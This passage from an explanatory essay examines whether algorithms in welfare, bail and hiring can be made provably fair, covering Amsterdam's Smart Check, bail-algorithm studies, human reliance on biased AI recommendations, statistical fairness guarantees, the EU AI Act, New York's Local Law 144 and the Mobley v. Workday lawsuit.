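Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought the project was wrong from the start. He had warned that a model corrected for migrants in general might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find. He also doubted it was right for a city to use past data to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Anke van der Vliet,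 a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so.

Berkers and Chen are right that a biased program can be an improvement if the alternative is worse. But Smart Check doesn't seem to have been an improvement. In the pilot it flagged more people than the caseworkers did, its flags were about as reliable as theirs, and it was biased against the same groups. A higher threshold might have changed the result. To find out, the city would have had to let the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications and flag the same number of them, because flagging more people usually catches more mistakes but also bothers more innocent applicants.

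Even if the model had clearly outperformed human caseworkers, that would not have answered de Zwart's or van der Vliet's objections. They were comparing Smart Check with a third option, a welfare office that puts less effort into suspecting applicants. Amsterdam had already moved in that direction once, in 2007, when it stopped visiting every applicant at home.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

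Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with human judges much more carefully, using bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and is supposed to base that decision on what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this and tested whether its decisions would have been better than the judges'.

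Comparing an algorithm with judges presents the same problem as judging a lender's decisions without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. When a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But when a judge releases someone the algorithm would have jailed, the records do show how that person behaved.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this, along with the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 get into trouble. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 14 get into trouble. The researchers can have the algorithm jail the ten highest-risk defendants of the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten got into trouble, that leaves 11 who did among the 80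 still free, compared with 14 among the stricter judge's 80. The calculation uses only observed outcomes.

In one simulation, the algorithm could have reduced "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing it. In the New York records, "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, because state law tells judges to consider the risk of flight. The researchers also considered whether judges had other aims, such as preventing violent crime in particular. The algorithm did better than the judges on every category of crime examined, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

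This is strong evidence that judges were misjudging risk, but it comes from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions and no judge could overrule them.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) later used the random assignment of judges to estimate how an algorithm would treat Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. In New York, it found that a machine-learning model recommended release more often for the white defendants, although the model had no data on race. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a program can have unequal error rates for the two groups and still put fewer Black defendants in jail than the judges do.

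### Whether programs are easier to fix than people

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail study and the study of hospital software that predicted costs, argued in a 2019 New York Times essay that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. For a study published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Detecting that bias took a large experiment, and the results didn't show any particular manager what to change. With the hospital software, researchers could run the program on thousands of patients, find the faulty label and test a replacement.

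Amsterdam's experience supports part of this argument. The city measured Smart Check's bias, changed the model and measured the bias again before anyone's benefits depended on the model, while its report on the caseworkers is still overdue. But the project also shows that a fix that works in tests can fail in use.

Inspecting a system also requires an owner who is willing to inspect it or let others do so. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

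Another objection is that a faulty program can affect everyone who applies, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only the people whose files they handle. The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud through a state system.

Uniformity can make things worse even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose that caseworkers and a program each wrongly flag 14% of honest applicants, and that everyone applies five times. If each application goes to a different caseworker and the mistakes are random, about 53% of people will face at least one needless investigation, but hardly anyone will face five. The program gives the same answer each time unless someone's circumstances change, so it flags the same 14% of people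 all five times and never flags the other 86%. Creel and Hellman's worry about lenders who all buy the same model applies here too.

Inconsistent decisions also harm people, however. A defendant may go to jail because a strict judge happened to be on duty that morning, whereas a uniform program's decision would not depend on who was on duty. Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to detect, because an auditor can find a program's repeated mistake by testing it once but must test each caseworker separately.

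### How people use an automated recommendation

A person and a program often make the decision together. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI to hire said they don't reject applicants without human review. In those organisations, the program, its data and the applicant's details can determine only the recommendation, and the decision also depends on what the reviewer does with it.

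Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how 528 people in the United States respond to biased AI recommendations when choosing candidates for interview. Each participant saw five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers invented the recommendations so that they could control the bias, and they based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked résumés.

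For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

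When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly, whichever group they favoured. Participants resisted slightly, and only when the bias was blatant. Even those who later called the advice poor were much less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs after seeing recommendations that excluded white candidates.

Participants had little reason to resist the advice, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and following it never meant choosing a worse one. They were also online volunteers rather than recruiters with a stake in the result. The researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. The findings are strongest as evidence of what hurried people do when candidates are hard to tell apart, which is common in hiring.

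According to the university's summary, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they connect racial groups with high or low status. In the paper, the test shifted choices by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. When the other candidates were Asian, the shift came from participants choosing fewer of them for low-status jobs, which does not clearly count as an improvement.

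Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, found more resistance. They asked 260 German speakers to review an algorithm's scores for job applicants and gave half of the participants scores biased in favour of German applicants over Turkish ones. Only 41% of those who saw biased scores reported bias, as did 12% of those who saw unbiased scores. Yet participants edited the biased scores more, by an average of 11.8 points compared with 9.5 for the unbiased ones, and generally lowered German applicants' scores and raised Turkish applicants'.

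Participants in the two experiments had different tasks. Someone who can edit each score might notice that two applicants with similar qualifications have different scores and correct them without thinking about ethnicity, but someone who has to pick three names has no such clue. The corrections were also small and went in both directions, so many of the biased scores would have remained biased.

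People may also be more willing to accept advice that confirms what they already believe. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants didn't follow an algorithm by default but were more likely to accept a negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped minority. If officials behave like this, human review will correct errors that hurt favoured groups more often than errors that hurt stereotyped minorities.

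The hiring experiments give this idea only weak support. In the German study, people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but neither those feelings nor prejudice predicted how much they changed the scores. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed recommendations that went against stereotypes as readily as those that matched them, and their implicit associations didn't predict their choices. Members of that team argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that simply requiring a person in the loop is not enough, because people can't adequately identify the bias they are supposed to catch.

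### When judges overrule the algorithm

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail decisions using a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release. On this account, judges may follow advice because it reduces the blame they would face for a mistake, even if it gives them no new information about the defendant.

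Judges also often overrule algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges are right to do so in a large mid-Atlantic city where they had used a risk score for years. The study compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who only prefers to release more people than the algorithm recommends will match its results at that higher rate, while one who spots something the algorithm missed will beat them.

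On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing one in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent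 crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail people with low risk scores in other cases.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse employees, and algorithmic predictions didn't make radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

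Banning overrides would therefore reduce recorded misconduct overall, but the court would lose what its best judges know. If every judge can override, the court keeps that knowledge but also gets the errors of the other 90%. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could teach weaker judges what the stronger ones pay attention to, or restrict overrides by those who don't improve. Either policy requires a court to identify its stronger and weaker judges. The two groups were similar in age, politics and experience. The only notable difference in background was that the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

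## What can be proved, tested or required by law

Angelova and colleagues could tell strong judges from weak ones because courts record what defendants do after release. The last premise of the guarantee claim is that people can check data and code in a similar way. A company that promises a fair system may be offering a mathematical proof, the result of a statistical test, or compliance with a law, each of which covers something different.

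### Proofs about an assumed population

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every possible input, not just those tried in a test. For example, a verifier might prove, without assuming anything about who will apply, that a lending program never gives different answers to two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex.

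However, any program that never reads an applicant's sex meets this specification, so the specification requires no more than fairness through unawareness. Amazon's CV program might also have passed, because it marked people down for the word "women's" and not for an entry in a field labelled "sex".

A program's code alone doesn't determine how it treats groups, since the share of women it accepts depends on which women apply. In *FairSquare* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues therefore gave their verifier two programs. One makes the decision, and the other, a population model, generates imaginary applicants with stated probabilities. The verifier works out which combinations of features lead to acceptance and adds up the probability of those combinations in each group.

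Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $30,000. In the population model, incomes follow a bell curve with an average of $40,000 in group A and $45,000 in group B, and a standard deviation of $10,000 in both. The rule approves 84% of group A and 93% of group B. The ratio is 0.90, so the verifier can prove that group A's approval rate is at least four-fifths of group B's, a common American benchmark. But if the real average in group A is $33,000, the rule approves only 62% of the group and the ratio is 0.66. The proof is correct for the population model, but the lender's actual applicants differ from that model.

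A program can be proved fair under a population model that is wrong. If every feature in the model is unrelated to sex, a verifier can prove demographic parity for any program that ignores sex, even one that hires people by height, which in reality differs between men and women. Developers usually build the model from data, so missing people and unseen outcomes are problems here too. Proving equalised odds is harder, because the model must describe who would repay as well as who applies.

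### How many cases a test needs

An auditor who runs a system on real cases doesn't need a population model, but does need enough cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, gives a number that is sufficient whatever the true rate is. If p is the true rate of some error and p̂ is the rate in n independent cases, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

To estimate a rate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor sets t to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives

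n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,612.

Only cases relevant to the error rate being measured count towards the required sample size. To measure a false negative rate, a lender needs 4,612 people in each group who defaulted. If 8% of borrowers default, the lender has to follow about 57,650 loans in each group.

Hoeffding's inequality usually gives a larger sample than an auditor needs. If the true rate is near 10%, the usual approximation gives about 860 cases. Fairness measures compare groups, which takes more data. An auditor who wants the estimated rates for two groups to both be within two points of the true rates needs about 5,480 relevant cases from each group by Hoeffding's inequality, and the estimated gap between the groups could still be off by up to four points.

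Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. The National Physical Laboratory found no errors when it tested the police's new face-recognition algorithm on 401 volunteers, about 134 from each of three ethnic groups. If each volunteer counts as one independent case, the true error rate for each group could still be up to about 2.2%, at 95% confidence.

### Algorithms that can return no model

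Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, built this kind of test into training. The user chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit on it, and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding the limit. Let g be the amount by which a model's true unfairness exceeds the limit. For an algorithm a trained on data D, the promise is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

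The algorithm keeps this promise in three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts and uses one part to find a promising model.
2. It uses the other part to calculate how unfair that model could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
3. If even this pessimistic figure is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose a lender allows a gap of at most five percentage points between two groups in how often it refuses people who would repay. A candidate model shows a gap of one point in the test data. If the data include 1,000 such people from each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a largest plausible true gap of about 10.4 points, so the algorithm returns no model. With 6,000 from each group and the same one-point gap, the largest plausible true gap is about 4.8 points, so the algorithm returns the same model it rejected before.

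Thomas and colleagues tested the method by predicting 43,303 Brazilian students' university grades from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The new algorithms kept the difference between these errors within the chosen limit but lost some accuracy, and they often returned no model when they had little data.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an unfair model, but it doesn't mean that a returned model is 95% likely to be fair. Suppose 1,000 lenders use the procedure, with δ at 5%, on a problem for which every available model is unfair. Up to about 50 of them might receive a model by chance, and all of those models would be unfair. The other lenders would get no model.

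A lender could also undermine the promise by submitting models until one passes. If it submits 20 unfair models to independent tests and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To judge what a pass means, an applicant would need to know how many other models failed.

The test also takes the labels as given. If the hospital in Obermeyer's study had run it on predicted costs, the test could have certified a model as equally accurate for Black and white patients even though the model understated how ill the Black patients were.

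Finally, the assurance applies only to people drawn from the same population as the test data, so it may not hold if that population changes, which is called distribution shift. Suppose a program wrongly flags 8% of innocent applicants in a test, and later a tenth of innocent applicants are of a kind that was absent from the test. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 7.2%, if the program flags none of the new kind, to 17.2%, if it flags all of them. Testing more of the original kinds of applicants would not narrow that range. Amsterdam's Smart Check treated nationalities nearly equally on stored records, but its bias reversed in the pilot.

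*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to cases where the proportions of different groups change. The fairness guarantees can still hold, provided the user knows the new proportions or can put bounds on them, and people within each group stay the same. The second condition would not be met if an industry collapsed and its workers became more likely to default.

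### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

A test that compares men with women and older people with younger ones can miss a serious problem. Suppose a fraud detector scores 100 innocent people of each kind, and wrongly flags these shares of them:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 40 and over | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| All ages | 20% | 20% | 20% |

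A program can have equal false positive rates by sex and by age even if all its false accusations fall on younger women and older men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Hans de Zwart worried about the same problem in Smart Check.

An auditor could check every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subgroups. At 4,612 relevant cases each, the audit would need about 4.7 million people. Even then, about 51 of the 1,024 estimates could be off by more than two points, because each has up to a 5% chance of an error that large. For all the estimates to be reliable at once, the audit would need about 13,300 cases per subgroup, or 13.6 million in total. The nearly 1,600 applications in Amsterdam's pilot would average fewer than two per subgroup.

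Kearns and colleagues make the problem manageable by giving small subgroups less weight. They require that

(subgroup's share of the relevant people) × |subgroup's error rate − overall error rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small number that the user chooses. An auditor can estimate this product from one moderately large sample. Finding the subgroup with the worst violation is still computationally hard in the worst case, so Kearns and colleagues use ordinary learning algorithms to search for it, and then retrain the model to reduce the violation.

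Because the method weights each subgroup's deviation from the average error rate by the subgroup's size, it protects people in large subgroups much better than people in small ones. With γ at 0.005, the error rate can differ from the average by up to five percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the relevant people, and by up to 50 points for one that makes up 1%. This is hard to avoid, because small samples provide little evidence about rare subgroups.

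### What the EU AI Act asks of data

Lawmakers don't need certainty to regulate automated decisions. They can require organisations to achieve a result (such as equal treatment), follow a process (such as an audit) or just disclose what they do.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing into law the claim that good data and good programming guarantee accuracy and fairness. Its recital 67, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces, describes high-quality data as vital to ensuring that a high-risk system works as intended and doesn't become a source of unlawful discrimination. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, public services and policing.

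Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take appropriate steps against them, and identify gaps in the data. They must pay particular attention to cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when patrols follow recorded crime. They must also address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Doing this properly might have shown a developer that hospital costs are a poor measure of illness.

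The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's 2021 proposal required complete, error-free data without qualification, a standard few real data sets could satisfy. The Commission's short summary above the current article still omits the qualifying words, though it warns that such summaries aren't binding.

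Article 10 therefore mostly regulates process. It sets a standard for the data but not for the decisions, so a developer could meet it and still have unequal error rates. This is sensible in one respect, because a law requiring both equal precision and equal error rates would often be impossible to satisfy. Older EU directives on equal treatment do regulate results, by prohibiting indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

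The article also does little about faults in hand-written rules. If a high-risk system doesn't involve training a model, the requirements apply only to its testing data. A system like Robodebt might fall outside the Act, since recital 12 excludes programs that carry out rules defined solely by people.

Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce it. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it the following July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

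Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless somebody significantly changes their design. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 10, even as its training data went out of date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

One change in the 2026 regulation makes it easier to check for bias. An auditor testing a program for racial bias usually needs to know people's race, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends that exception to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, where the data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias.

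The organisation may use these records only if it cannot find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic data. It may not pass the records to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. These rules protect people's privacy, but they make it hard for an outsider to repeat the test. If the mix of applicants later changes, the organisation may have to collect the information again to find out whether its correction still works.

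### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

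The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to publish that figure, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

The ratio has the same weakness as demographic parity, because a tool that picked candidates at random would tend to get a ratio close to 1. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, the audit also measures only one type of bias against a narrow set of groups. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it can't reveal discrimination by age or disability. The city's rules require ratios for combinations of sex and race, but they let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

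*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The results can differ if recruiters override the tool more often for some candidates than for others.

The law also defines the tools it covers narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that it covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is outside the law. But Wilson and colleagues found that people often follow biased recommendations they are free to ignore, so a tool can shape most of an employer's decisions without formally being given the most weight.

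Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and few have concluded that it does. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is hiding a tool, has none, or considers its tool exempt.

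The evidence is stronger that the city was failing to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about automated hiring tools never reached the department.

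According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

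### Mobley v. Workday

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, job applicants can bring a disparate-impact claim by showing that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, sex, religion or national origin, without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to its business. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

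A lawsuit in California is testing how this applies to a software company. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software to thousands of organisations. He alleges that its screening tools unlawfully discriminated by race, age and disability in rejecting his applications for more than 100 jobs. No court has found that the tools discriminated against anybody.

Workday argued early on that it wasn't an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In another ruling, she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants,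 HR Dive reported. Workday then asked to appeal that point before trial, but she refused in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which claims could proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she allowed claims under California's employment law because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, an agent can be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. She also allowed a claim that the tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out the theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. At this stage, a judge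 assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would be unlawful.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need to prove their claims. Workday tests its software for bias and mentions this in a public fact sheet. But on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it didn't have to hand over the test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both. The judge also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' records of applicants, because it had no legal right to demand them from the customers.

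This seriously weakens the premise that people can check the data and code. Statistical methods for testing the software exist, and Workday has apparently used some, but the people who say it harmed them can't see the results. The ruling also gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. Privilege has some merit, since a company that had to disclose every bad result might decide not to test.

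On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim and that the proposed classes could include millions. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained for the case didn't include it.

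Workday's argument from the applicants' own accounts is weaker. They described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been turned down, so their accounts would be similar even if the features made rejection much more likely. A useful comparison would need selection rates for everyone who applied, with and without the features. The judge is due to hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

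### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory on which much of the case depends. In Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided that September to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also moved to drop it from the rules on lending.

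But an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, as Mobley is doing. Applicants have lost a public agency that might investigate for them and could legally demand records. In 2024 the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's case.

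The executive order argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race and racially balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits. New Haven, Connecticut, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had thereby discriminated against the firefighters who passed. Opponents also say that outcomes can be unequal without anyone being at fault. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, a court that applies one threshold to accurate risk estimates still detains one group more often than another.

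Defenders reply that a gap isn't a violation in itself. The law only requires an employer to justify the practice behind it, and a practice that predicts performance can be justified. They also argue that a law limited to intentional discrimination would hardly apply to software. Nobody in Toronto who sorted pupils alphabetically meant to delay Chinese-Canadian children's schooling, and the developers who predicted hospital costs weren't trying to withhold care from Black patients.

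The evidence on equally accurate models strengthens the defenders' case. A lender that can choose among such models may be able to reduce a disparity with little loss of accuracy, and disparate-impact law gives it a reason to look. The objection about balancing remains, because the lender has to know applicants' race to compare the models, and some people will consider it discrimination to choose a model partly for its racial effects. Others see a difference between choosing one rule for everybody and throwing out results after people have earned them.

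States can keep stricter rules whatever the federal government does. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, that require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use. The prohibition covers AI that has the effect of discriminating, so an applicant needn't prove intent. The amendments also bar employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An employer can easily remove ZIP codes from its data, but its software may be able to infer similar information from an applicant's school.
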